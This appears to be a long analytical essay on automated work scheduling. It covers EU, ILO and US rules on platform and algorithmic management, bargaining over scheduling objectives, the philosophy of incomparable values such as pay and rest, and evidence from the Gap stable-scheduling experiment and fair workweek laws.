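The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through apps and websites. About 43 million people in the EU work for such companies, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) is a global standard for the same kind of company. The EU's AI Act applies to workplaces more generally, including a care home that uses AI to draw up its rotas. California's AB 701 is a law on warehouse quotas.

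| Law | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms in the EU | National laws were due by 2 December 2026; four of 27 countries were on time |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, among other uses | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Platforms in countries that ratify it | Adopted on 12 June 2026; takes effect a year after the second ratification |
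| California's AB 701 | Quotas in large warehouses | In force since January 2022 |

Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions fear other countries will use the directive to weaken their existing labour laws. Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries that had adopted the required laws by 1 December. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, also lists Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a country passes its own law, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

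The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed the rules for employment by 16 months. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, is that the technical standards for these systems are not ready.

An employer can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a manager approve each rota. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a human role matters only as evidence that the software does a narrow or preparatory task. The draft also treats AI components that jointly influence a decision as one system, so an employer could not avoid the category by using one AI tool to set the weights and another to build the rota. Angene (2026), in *EU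 Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, expects the final version by the end of the year.

### Laws that mainly require disclosure

Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms must tell workers which main parameters an automated system uses to make decisions, and the relative importance of each. They must inform workers' representatives before introducing a system and before any change that affects working conditions. These duties also cover systems that only support a human decision.

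Bargainers need this information, but it may not reveal the trade-off rates, just as the published weights of a composite index may not. A platform could probably comply by disclosing that punctuality counts for 40% and location for 35%, without showing how many late arrivals would make a courier lose the Saturday shift. Representatives can have an expert help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one if the cost is proportionate. The expert should first ask how each factor is scaled, because the trade-off rates depend on the scales as well as the weights.

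Workers can also ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports. They can request a review of the decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a human may suspend or dismiss someone. Regulators began acting on automated dismissals before the directive's deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

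Every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform has to act, which can mean modifying the system or shutting it down. If it finds that the system leaves couriers with little free time but breaches nobody's rights, the article on evaluations doesn't require any change, though the representatives could use this evidence in the next negotiation.

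Platforms must also consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change how one is used, but they can still go ahead over workers' objections.

The AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and providers to assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These requirements could rule out a dangerous objective, but they give workers no say in choosing among safe ones.

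The ILO convention requires less disclosure than the directive. Platforms would have to tell workers that they use automated systems and how far these affect working conditions, but not which parameters the systems use or how heavily each is weighted. Countries must also ensure "responsible use" of the systems, which the convention links to fundamental rights at work without giving a test for whether an objective is acceptable. It also obliges countries to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a platform could well argue that this includes its weights.

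### Laws that restrict the objective itself

One article of the Platform Work Directive goes beyond disclosure and bars platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their safety or their physical or mental health. A dispatcher that rewarded couriers for dangerously fast deliveries would presumably break this rule, even if the platform published the formula. However, the rule covers only people who have an employment relationship with the platform or whom the law treats as having one. It also sets no threshold for undue pressure, so its effect will depend on courts and inspectors. The directive applies the high maximum fines of EU data protection law to breaches of its articles on data, disclosure and review, but lets each country set the penalties for breaking this rule.

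The directive also restricts what an objective can take into account. Automated systems may not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or infer a person's health or religion. This protects, for example, a courier whose refusal to work Friday evenings might reveal their religion. It may also prevent a platform from trying to reduce stress directly, because the system would need data on who is stressed. The platform would then have to rely on indirect indicators such as hours, breaks and waiting times.

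California's AB 701 bars warehouses from requiring workers to meet quotas that prevent them from taking their meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety law. Employers must also give each worker a written description of the quotas that apply to them, but they can otherwise set whatever quotas they like.

General discrimination law can also apply to scoring rules. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The ruling made that way of ranking couriers unlawful but let Deliveroo choose what to replace it with.

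German law gives workers more control over rotas than any of these. A works council has a right of co-determination over when the working day starts and ends and how hours are spread across the week, so the employer needs its agreement. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with members from both sides and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. In a care home with a works council, this right covers most of what a rota's objective deals with. The managers in the OECD experiment were therefore consulting people with real power over working hours, and the same consultations might go less well in a country where workers have no such power.

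### If the employer can impose the system

The most obvious objection to negotiated objectives is that employers usually have the stronger position. In Nash's theory of bargaining, if both sides value each euro equally, each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Suppose new scheduling software would save a care home €100 a week, and the home and its staff negotiate over how to share the money. If the home can't use the software without an agreement, each side gets €50. If the home can impose the software, but resistance from the staff would waste €20 of the saving, it would get €80 without a deal, so a deal adds only €20. The home then gets €90 and the staff get €10.

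A right to be consulted leaves staff in the second situation, while co-determination puts them closer to the first. The hotel study shows what the second situation can be like for an individual. The attendants initially liked the idea of an app that let them accept or reject extra rooms, but by the second session they had concluded that nobody could realistically press "reject" without risking her job. Simet and Bacciarelli describe drivers in a dozen countries who accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings.

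Supporters of bargaining can reply that these are cases of people refusing alone, and that workers form unions because refusing alone is risky. The attendants who couldn't refuse a room had still together won limits on checkout rooms. Statutory rest rules also limit what a weak union can concede. Still, a poor agreement can be worse than none if it lets the employer present a harsh objective as the staff's own choice. A union with little power may therefore do better to insist on disclosure and refuse to sign.

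### Majorities and minorities among the staff

Workers' interests also conflict with one another. Suppose a new rule gives seven of the ten carers five more points of rest each and costs the other three 15 points each. It would win a vote by seven to three, although total rest would fall by 10 points. Similarly, Spektor and colleagues warn that if senior attendants could refuse rooms, the work might fall to junior ones.

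An agreement can limit this by covering only what the staff have to share, such as the budget, the floors and how to settle clashes over a shift, and letting each person set their own weights. It can also protect individuals directly, for example by requiring the home to get a carer's consent, or compensate her, before any change that reduces her rest by more than 10 points. Discrimination law offers further protection when the losing group is, say, mostly women or mostly disabled. New recruits who get every Sunday shift have less protection, and they are also the least likely to be on the negotiating committee.

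### Agreements that change too slowly

A supplier can update its software overnight, but a collective agreement may run for years, and even the directive's evaluations are up to two years apart. If every adjustment needed new talks, either the home would keep using a rule that no longer suited anyone, or the manager would quietly ignore the agreement.

The two sides can instead agree on a range and a procedure. They might let the manager vary the weight on hours between 0.45 and 0.55, and require a joint committee's approval for anything outside that range. For other changes, they could rerun the last three months of scheduling with the new settings and send the change to the committee if it would have moved more than one shift in twenty. This test would also catch a software update that changed the results without changing any published weight. Some delay in changing the rules is useful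 because staff arrange childcare and second jobs around the rules they know.

### Workplaces with no representatives

Many workers have nobody to negotiate for them. If platform workers have no representatives, the directive only requires the platform to inform them directly, in writing, of decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change one. Representatives of self-employed couriers can use some of the directive's information and review rights, but only to protect the couriers' personal data.

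The law can make it easier for workers to organise. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give workers a private channel for contacting one another and their representatives, which matters for couriers who may never meet. It also requires EU countries to take steps to encourage collective bargaining in platform work. A sector-wide agreement could cover small employers that have no union. In a care home with ten carers, everyone could meet and vote on the rules.

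However, a meeting gives workers no power if the owner is free to ignore their vote. Until they have that power, they will depend more on laws like California's, which protects warehouse workers from certain quotas whether or not they have a union.

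## Whether the goods of work can be compared

Negotiation can determine which rota a care home runs without showing which rota is better for the people who work it. The views described so far differ on whether two rotas can always be compared in this way. A composite index ranks every pair of rotas, whereas a range of weights leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose Ana has worked rota A, which gives her more of the paid hours she wants, and rota B, which gives her more rest. Must there be a fact about which is better for her?

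### Values without a common unit

Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who could not put the side and diagonal of a square on a single scale of numbers. Pay and rest may well be incommensurable, but we can still rank options that contain them. In Chang's example, no unit measures both justice and mercy, yet proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy in not writing a ticket. Similarly, we can tell without a common unit for pay and rest that a rota that adds five paid minutes a week but removes every day off for a month is worse for nearly anyone.

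If neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good, no common unit can measure the value of both, because measuring them in that unit would show that one was better or that they were equal. But options that lack a common unit can still be ranked. So "you can't measure pay and rest on one scale" is a good objection to an exact trade-off rate, but it doesn't show that the choice between two rotas has no right answer.

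Chang also points out that every comparison is made in some respect. Rota A is better for Ana's earnings and rota B is better for her recovery. A manager and a union may seem to disagree about which rota is better when the manager means better for the residents and the union means better for the staff. The question here is which rota is better for the carer, all things considered.

### The small-improvement argument

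The best-known argument that some options are unranked uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career either as a clarinettist or as a lawyer. It has four steps:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The same musical career with $10 more in salary is better than the original musical career.
3. The improved musical career is still not better than the legal one.
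4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. They are therefore not equally good.

The care home's rotas have the same structure. Suppose the home raises A's score for hours from 90 to 92 and leaves rest at 40. The new rota, A+, scores higher than A whenever the weight on hours is above zero. But if that weight can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, A+ is still unranked against B, because it scores 60.8 to B's 72 at 0.4 and 76.4 to B's 66 at 0.7.

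A larger improvement can settle the comparison. If A's rest rose from 40 to 60, A would tie with B at a weight of 0.4 and beat it at every higher weight in the range. Raising A's hours instead, even to 100, would not be enough, because A would still lose by 64 to 72 at a weight of 0.4.

The rotas illustrate the argument but don't support it, because the result follows from the decision to allow a range of weights. With a single weight, one of the premises always fails. B is better than A at a weight of 0.5 and worse at 0.6. At exactly 4/7 they tie, so A+, with its two extra points, is better than B. Someone who believes in one correct weight therefore has to explain why the premises seem true of the two careers.

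### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepts the argument as it stands. He holds that there is no further fact about how the two careers compare, but that a person is justified in choosing either because there are good reasons for each.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar position by arguing that if a comparison has no practical use, there is no truth about its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes her view that ranking all works of art by their intrinsic value would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang replies that people sometimes do need to make the comparisons Anderson has in mind. A care home that has to publish a rota needs to compare rotas, so Anderson's argument gives it little help.

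Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, agrees with Raz that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. They may stand in a fourth relation, being *on a par*. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang thinks that a small difference in one dimension can't make two comparable things incomparable. Since Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, she concludes that he is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

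The same argument applies to the rotas. B is clearly better than D, which scores 60 for hours and 40 for rest. Adding one point at a time to the hours score turns D into A in 30 steps. With weights from 0.4 to 0.7, B ranks above the rota that scores 77 for hours but not the one that scores 78. Raz could say that comparability ends there. Chang would say that the relation changes from "better" to "on a par", and that both are ways of being comparable.

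Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the principle about small differences works like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. *Parity and comparability* raises the worry that the principle assumes what Chang needs to prove. This seems right, since anyone who believes in incomparability expects it to begin somewhere in the series.

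Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, identifies another problem with adding a fourth relation. Suppose A+ is a slightly better version of A. If being on a par counts as being "at least as good", then A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A+. It should follow that A is at least as good as A+, which is false. Hsieh argues that a choice can be justified even between incomparable options, so we don't need a fourth relation to make sense of such choices.

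Parity may be simpler than Chang supposes. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, defines it using only facts about which things are better than which. If the definition works, a system with all those facts would need no extra data to identify parity.

### Vagueness and ignorance

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks that hard choices are borderline cases of "better". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, one rota may be neither clearly better than another nor clearly not better, even to someone who knows every detail of both. On this view, either one rota is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which.

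Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for true incomparability. His argument depends on a "collapsing principle", which holds that A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A but not false that A is better than B. His reason is that A then has an advantage, and any advantage is enough to make it better.

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds Broome's principle dubious, and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, give a counterexample. Suppose a sculptor is halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, so it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By Broome's principle, the statue is therefore heavier. By the same reasoning,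 the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Both could be true only if part of the crown belonged to the statue and part didn't, which is absurd.

Hard choices could still be cases of vagueness even if Broome's argument fails. Everyone accepts that words like "better" are vague, so this explanation requires no new relation between values. Chang replies that stipulating an answer in a borderline case of baldness leaves nothing to argue about, but a person who settled on law by stipulation would still face the question of which career to choose. Dorr and colleagues answer that the point where a career stops being good is also vague, and that disputes about this are no less serious than disputes about which career is better.

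Other philosophers, the epistemicists, think that there is a precise answer but that people don't know it. Ignorance certainly explains some of the difficulty at work. Ana may not know how she will feel after three months of short gaps between shifts, and better information could settle her choice. But the choice may stay hard even after she has learned all such facts. Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons are inherently imprecise, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". An epistemicist has to hold that there is a further fact about how much rest is worth to Ana, which even complete information about her body, finances and wishes might not reveal.

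### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues defend the most general claim, that any two things that can be good at all are comparable in how good they are. They begin with ordinary inferences, such as the one from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." This inference seems obviously valid, but if the two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false.

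A second argument starts from the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose a long series of clarinet careers, each paying $10 more than the last, starts with one that isn't good and ends with one that is. Somewhere in the series, an extra $10 makes the career good. According to the small-improvement argument, some legal career should be unranked against both the last clarinet career that isn't good and the first that is. But if the legal career is good, it is better than the last clarinet career that isn't. If the legal career isn't good, the first good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it can't be unranked against both.

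*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) disputes the arguments that use this principle. Someone who believes in incomparability can reject the principle itself, but then has to explain why it sounds so obvious. Because it sounds obvious, the argument is more than a point about words.

Dorr and colleagues also try to explain why the small-improvement argument is tempting. When people say that neither career is better, they may mean that neither is *definitely* better, just as they might call someone "not bald, but not not bald". People also use "equally good" loosely. The chair of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be pedantic to object that, if so, one more term of teaching would have put one of them ahead.

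The argument for full comparability supports the existence of a complete ranking but gives no method for finding it. Even if the argument is right, the care home may be unable to find the correct weight on rest. Full comparability is compatible with vagueness, so one rota could be better for Ana, or the two could be equally good for her, without anyone being able to tell which.

### Goods that outrank others

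Some people who say that safety and pay can't be compared mean instead that safety matters more. The philosopher James Griffin distinguished two forms of this view. One good *trumps* another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. Two goods are *discontinuous* if enough of the first is worth more than any amount of the second, or if, once people have enough of the second, more of it no longer matters compared with the first. Both forms are compatible with a complete ranking of the options.

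Trumping is implausible for safety at work. It would require a system to choose a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of injury over €1,000 a week more for everyone, and hardly any worker would want that.

Discontinuity is more plausible, and a single number can represent it. Suppose that having a colleague's help with heavy lifting is worth 15 points to a carer, and that *p* extra euros a week are worth 10*p*/(*p* + 100) points. Then €100 is worth 5 points, €900 is worth 9, and no amount is worth as much as 10, so no pay rise makes up for losing the help. But the carer loses this protection if the system adds up scores across the staff. If two colleagues each gained €900, their combined 18 points would outweigh the 15 the carer lost. This is another reason to apply safety floors to each worker separately.

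### Whether some goods have no price

Raz claims, more radically, that treating some goods as exchangeable for money misunderstands them. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is because refusing to compare the value of companionship with that of money is part of being a companion. Someone who does compare them may have a fulfilling life in other ways but can't have that kind of relationship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

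Dignity at work fits this account quite well. Suppose a warehouse offers its staff €5 for every toilet break they skip. Many would find the offer insulting, and raising it to €10 wouldn't help, because part of respecting people is not offering to buy such things from them. A system that allocates work makes the same trade, without paying the worker, if its objective lets more parcels make up for fewer toilet breaks.

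Raz's argument fits safety less well. A care home could always reduce accidents by adding another person to the night shift, but every home stops adding staff at some point. It therefore trades some safety for money whether or not it states a price, and stating one would let the staff object that it is too low. Raz's argument still supports refusing to let a manager buy an individual's consent to a serious danger.

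Chang objects that Raz's account depends on social conventions, which vary. A bonus for working on Christmas Day may be welcome in one workplace and cause offence in another. This is less of a problem for a scheduler than for a theory of value, because a home can ask its staff which offers they would find insulting.

Regret is weaker evidence that goods can't be compared. A carer who misses her daughter's school play to work a well-paid shift may regret it and still think she chose correctly. Griffin's explanation is that the money doesn't replace what she missed, which can be true even when one option is clearly better.

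### Whether unranked options make an agent exploitable

A common argument for complete rankings is that agents without them can lose money for nothing through a series of trades that philosophers call a *money pump*. Suppose the care home runs A+, and an agency that manages its rotas offers to switch it to B. The two are unranked, so the home may accept. The agency then offers A, which is also unranked against B, and the home accepts again. The agency then charges €10 to restore A+, which is better than A and worth the fee. The home is back on A+ with €10 less, and the agency can repeat the process.

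The home may make each of the first two switches but doesn't have to, so it can escape by declining. Broome replies that by choosing B over A+, the home has also implicitly chosen B over anything worse than A+, including A. It should therefore refuse A unless it is willing to disown its first decision. Changing its mind is not irrational, even if it ends up worse off than it could have been, but endorsing both decisions at once would be puzzling.

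Software that compares each new draft of a rota with earlier ones can follow this rule, as long as someone can record a reason for reconsidering. Two homes with identical staff and identical options might then have to choose differently because they had rejected different rotas in the past. That seems a minor drawback, especially since a stable rota is itself valuable to people who need to arrange childcare.

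The philosopher Caspar Hare describes a different problem, which arises under uncertainty. Suppose next month is equally likely to be busy or quiet. Plan X uses rota A if it is busy and B if it is quiet, plan Y does the reverse, and X adds two points of hours in both cases. In either case, the rota under X is unranked against the rota under Y. Yet X offers the same chances of A and B as Y, plus the extra points, and Hare argues that this is reason enough to choose it. A system with a range of weights will choose X if it averages each plan's scores over the two cases before comparing them, because X then scores higher at every weight. If it compares the plans case by case, it will wrongly report a hard choice.

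### When better in one way is better overall

The care home's rejection of rota D and the second step of the small-improvement argument both depend on the principle that one option is better overall than another if it is better in one dimension and at least as good in all the others. Hedden and Muñoz call this *Strong Pareto* in *Dimensions of Value* and defend it against several philosophers who doubt it.

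Chang's doubts come from *organic unities*, wholes whose value depends on how their parts fit together. A murder-mystery epilogue might add something to *Pride and Prejudice* and still spoil the novel. Likewise, more pleasure might make a life worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters, it should count as a dimension too. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. If balance is minus twice the difference between the two scores, the first life scores 0 for balance and the second scores −100. The second life is now worse in one dimension, so the principle doesn't imply that it is better overall.

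On the same formula, A scores −100 for balance, A+ −104, B and D −40 each, and C −30, so A+ no longer dominates A, and A no longer dominates D. B and C still dominate D, so the home can still reject D.

Another apparent exception is having too much of a good thing. Hedden and Muñoz say that the real dimension in such cases is closeness to the ideal amount. The care home's score for hours already measures how closely staff's hours match the hours they want. A system that counted only hours would treat a 70-hour week as an improvement for someone who wanted 40.

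Their defence is convincing, but it saves the principle only if the list of dimensions is complete. A designer whose list omits balance can still reject a good rota as "dominated".

Hedden and Muñoz also reject a stronger principle, on which an option is better overall if it is better in one dimension and *not worse* in the others. The difference matters when options can be unranked within a dimension. Suppose that for each of three carers, a week of mornings and a week of nights are unranked, even with a small bonus for working mornings.

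| Carer | Rota E | Rota F | Rota G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nights | Mornings with bonus | Mornings |
| Bea | Mornings | Nights | Mornings with bonus |
| Carla | Mornings with bonus | Mornings | Nights |

E is better than F for Carla, and the two are unranked for Ana and Bea, so the stronger principle ranks E above F. By the same reasoning, F ranks above G because of Ana, and G ranks above E because of Bea. A scheduler that followed this principle could keep switching between the three rotas forever. Instead, when two rotas are unranked for a carer, it should treat that as a possible reason not to rank them overall.

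### What this means for an objective

The readings differ in what they would have the care home do about A and B:

| Reading | Is one rota better, or are they equal? | Suitable objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, but nobody knows which | A precise score from the best estimate of the weights |
| Vagueness | Yes, but it is indeterminate which | A range of weights, or one weight that the home adopts by decision |
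| Full comparability | Yes, though it may be indeterminate which | The same as for vagueness, or for ignorance if the answer is precise |
| Incomparability | No | A range of weights, with unranked choices left to someone |
| Parity | No, but they are comparable | The same, with a commitment to whatever that person chooses |

If the problem is ignorance of the correct weight, the home can treat every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 as equally likely to be correct. This is equivalent to using the middle weight, and it makes B the better bet. On the other readings, there is no single correct weight, so these probabilities have nothing to describe. The home could still adopt the middle weight, much as a legislature picks a voting age, but it should present this as a decision rather than a finding.

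A system that uses a range also has to compare rotas at each weight, not just by their lowest and highest scores. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, discusses the philosopher Joshua Gert's rule that one thing is better than another only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. A's scores run from 60 to 75 and A+'s from 60.8 to 76.4. These ranges overlap, so the rule doesn't rank A+ above A, even though A+ scores higher at every weight. Chang rejects Gert's rule and doubts that any reasonable rule for comparing such ranges can capture parity.

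An experiment could show how much of the difficulty comes from ignorance. The home could let staff work each rota for a month, then ask them to choose between B and A plus a weekly bonus of €2, €5, €10 or €20. If Ana is indifferent between A and B, even €2 should nearly always persuade her to take A. If they are unranked for her, she should still have no settled preference across a range of bonuses. The home would need to repeat the questions to distinguish this from inattention. If the range shrinks as people gain experience, they probably lacked information at first. If it stays wide among people who know both rotas well, more surveys are unlikely to produce a precise weight.

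The experiment would measure preferences, which are only evidence of what is better for someone. It also couldn't separate incomparability, parity and vagueness, because all three predict the same hesitation. Choosing among them requires argument, for example about whether someone who believes in incomparability can explain why a good career seems bound to be better than one that isn't good. For a care home, the experimental result would matter more than that choice, because it would show whether to spend more on asking staff about their trade-offs or to agree on who decides when their answers don't settle the question.

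## How far workers' well-being and output conflict

The care home's staff and owner bargain over λ, the euros a week the home will spend per point of staff well-being. How much they gain or lose by bargaining depends on the net cost of better rotas. Rota B costs €50 a week more than rota A and adds five points of well-being, so the software picks it only if λ is above €10. If better-rested staff call in sick less often and this saves €30 a week in agency cover, B costs only €20 more, and any λ above €4 is enough. If the saving is €70, B is the cheaper rota, and the software picks it even if the home places no value on well-being.

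If good schedules generally pay for themselves, the staff and the owner have little to bargain over and mainly need to count the costs properly. If good schedules don't pay for themselves, the choice of λ matters a lot. Other conflicts remain either way. Ana and Bea can't both have the only free Saturday, and Ana still has to choose between paid hours and rest.

### Steadier shifts at Gap

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment at the US clothing retailer Gap, described in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018). Gap's operations department used a sales forecast to set each store's budget of labour hours, and scheduling software divided those hours among staff according to their stated availability. The resulting schedules changed from day to day and week to week.

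The experiment ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Gap had just required all its US stores to post schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which a store can cancel a few hours before they start. Nine control stores made only these changes. In the other 19, managers also agreed to:

- let staff swap shifts through an app
- use standard start and end times
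- give each person similar days and times from week to week
- offer a core group of part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week
- in 13 of the stores, add staff at times when the data suggested this would raise sales, with head office paying for them

The software kept producing schedules as before, and managers usually overrode some or all of them.

Schedules became only slightly steadier. In the best quarter, a part-timer's chance of having shifts at the same time of day was 66% in the treatment stores and 62% in the control stores. In weeks with the new practices, 41% of shifts had their start or end time changed by at least 15 minutes, compared with 46% in other weeks.

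Sales rose much more than such small changes would suggest. Williams and colleagues first reported a 7% increase in median sales. In the later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2022), Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues put the increase at 3.3%. That estimate counts every store assigned to the new practices, however well its manager followed them. Labour fell by 1.8%, so productivity (sales per hour of labour) rose by 5.1%.

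Staff benefited too, though less clearly. In *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (2019), Williams, Lambert and colleagues found that self-rated sleep quality improved by 6–8%, or about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. Results for stress and money problems depended on the statistical model, and there was no clear average effect on conflict between work and family. Only 48% of eligible staff answered the surveys. Staff in the treatment stores also knew about the programme, which may have influenced how they rated their sleep.

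### Where the gain came from

Kesavan and colleagues attribute the gain to staff putting in more effort and stores carrying out their plans better. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* adds that staff were late less often. Experienced sales staff also became less likely to leave, although overall turnover did not change.

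Customers caused less of the instability than retailers tend to assume. Changes in the number of visitors explained only 30% of the variation in a store's weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed promotions after schedules had been posted, gave wrong delivery figures and announced executive visits at short notice. One manager expected 250 boxes and got 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit that required 100 to 150 extra hours of work. Some of the remaining 70% came from staff who couldn't work as planned, and because the managers' accounts come from interviews, they don't show how much head office caused.

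A firm can keep running such schedules for years because it sees its payroll but not the sales it loses. Gap's head office sent emails around the district with stores that went over their hours highlighted in red. The emails didn't list the customers who left because nobody could find their size. Software that minimises payroll also leaves out lost sales, so its users will see a conflict between good schedules and profit that may not exist.

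### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment can't separate the effect of steadier schedules from that of extra staff, because 13 of the 19 treatment stores got both. The extra staffing cost only about $31,200, compared with an estimated $2.9 million in additional sales, but it could still have had a large effect because the research team chose the hours when more staff were most likely to raise sales. To work out the return, Gap would have to subtract from those sales the cost of the clothes and of managers' time, which the team did not measure.

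Some of the benefit to Gap may have been a loss to its staff. More than a third of the productivity gain came from using less labour, and about half of the part-timers wanted more hours. At the programme's peak, staff worked an average of 18.3 hours a week in the treatment stores and 19.9 in the control stores. Part of the difference may have been voluntary, since people who used the swapping app tended to give up more hours than they picked up. However, the average week of the 77 part-timers who got the soft guarantee rose from 21 hours to 26, and early analysis found no sign that colleagues lost hours as a result.

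Selection among the stores was a limited problem, because the managers of only two stores declined to take part, and the rest agreed before they knew which group they would be in. However, three stores that had tested the programme stayed in the treatment group without randomisation. Gap also volunteered for the study and helped to fund it, and a retailer less interested in the programme might carry it out badly.

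The experiment also does not measure the cost of two weeks' notice, because both groups had it. When the study ended, Gap shortened the notice period to ten days.

### Laws that require notice

Evidence on advance notice of schedules comes from US fair workweek laws. San Francisco's took effect in 2015, and nine other places have followed. Most of these laws require 14 days' notice and extra pay for late changes, and let workers refuse a shift that starts too soon after their last one. Schneider and Harknett (2026), in *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*, review nine evaluations, three of which they co-wrote.

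Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) studied Seattle's law in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*. They surveyed workers at large retail and food companies before the law and in the two years after it. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change among workers the law covers with the change among similar workers elsewhere. The Seattle sample had 754 workers at the start, and the comparison group had 5,394 at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas.

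Relative to the comparison group, the share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 11 percentage points, the share who slept well by 11 and the share who were happy by 7. The share who had trouble affording food, housing, bills or medical care fell by 10 points, and psychological distress did not change. The design assumes that Seattle would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other areas, and Harknett and colleagues had no earlier data to check this. The effects were somewhat weaker when they compared Seattle with its suburbs, perhaps because employers there had changed their practices too.

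Harknett and colleagues estimate that eliminating all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31% to 80%. This seems far too optimistic. The law removed only half of one kind on average, so the estimate is valid only if the effect continues for a change six times as large. It is also valid only if the law helped people solely by making schedules more predictable, but extra pay for late changes could reduce hardship directly.

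*Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbeláez, 2026) studies five laws together, using data on 87,123 workers. The share with two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, and the share who had recently closed one night and opened the next morning fell by 8. The paper found no sign that employers made up for this by cutting wages, benefits or usual hours. These results are averages, however, and Harvard Kennedy School reports that workers in Chicago lost a few hours a week.

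Company records support the results on notice. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* uses data from seven retail chains in Los Angeles, where the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%. But start times and weekly hours did not become steadier.

Opponents of these laws predict that employers will avoid late changes by scheduling fewer hours to begin with. The Los Angeles study tested this prediction, as did four other studies that Schneider and Harknett review (Yelowitz; Gruber; Pickens and Sojourner; Ananat and colleagues).

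| Study | Law | Effect on hours or jobs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelowitz | San Francisco, Seattle, Oregon, New York | Part-time work up 9 points, mostly among people who wanted full-time work | Assumes that people work in the city where they live |
| Gruber | Oregon | No overall effect, but in some models men gained jobs and hours and women lost them | Includes some salaried staff the law does not cover |
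| Pickens and Sojourner | New York (fast food) | No effect on total employment | Employers may not have complied |
| Ananat and colleagues | Emeryville, California | Fewer but longer working days, with no significant change in weekly hours | Started with only 96 workers, all parents |
| *The Real Effects* | Los Angeles | No evidence of cuts in hours, hiring or store opening times | Only seven chains |

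An earlier version of the Los Angeles study, based on three chains, found that hiring fell by 12% in Philadelphia. Kwon and Raman later removed the Philadelphia analysis, so this figure deserves little weight. The Oregon result is more troubling, because a law can shift hours from one group of workers to another without changing the total. Gruber suggests that managers may see men as easier to schedule within the rules, or as more willing to tolerate violations.

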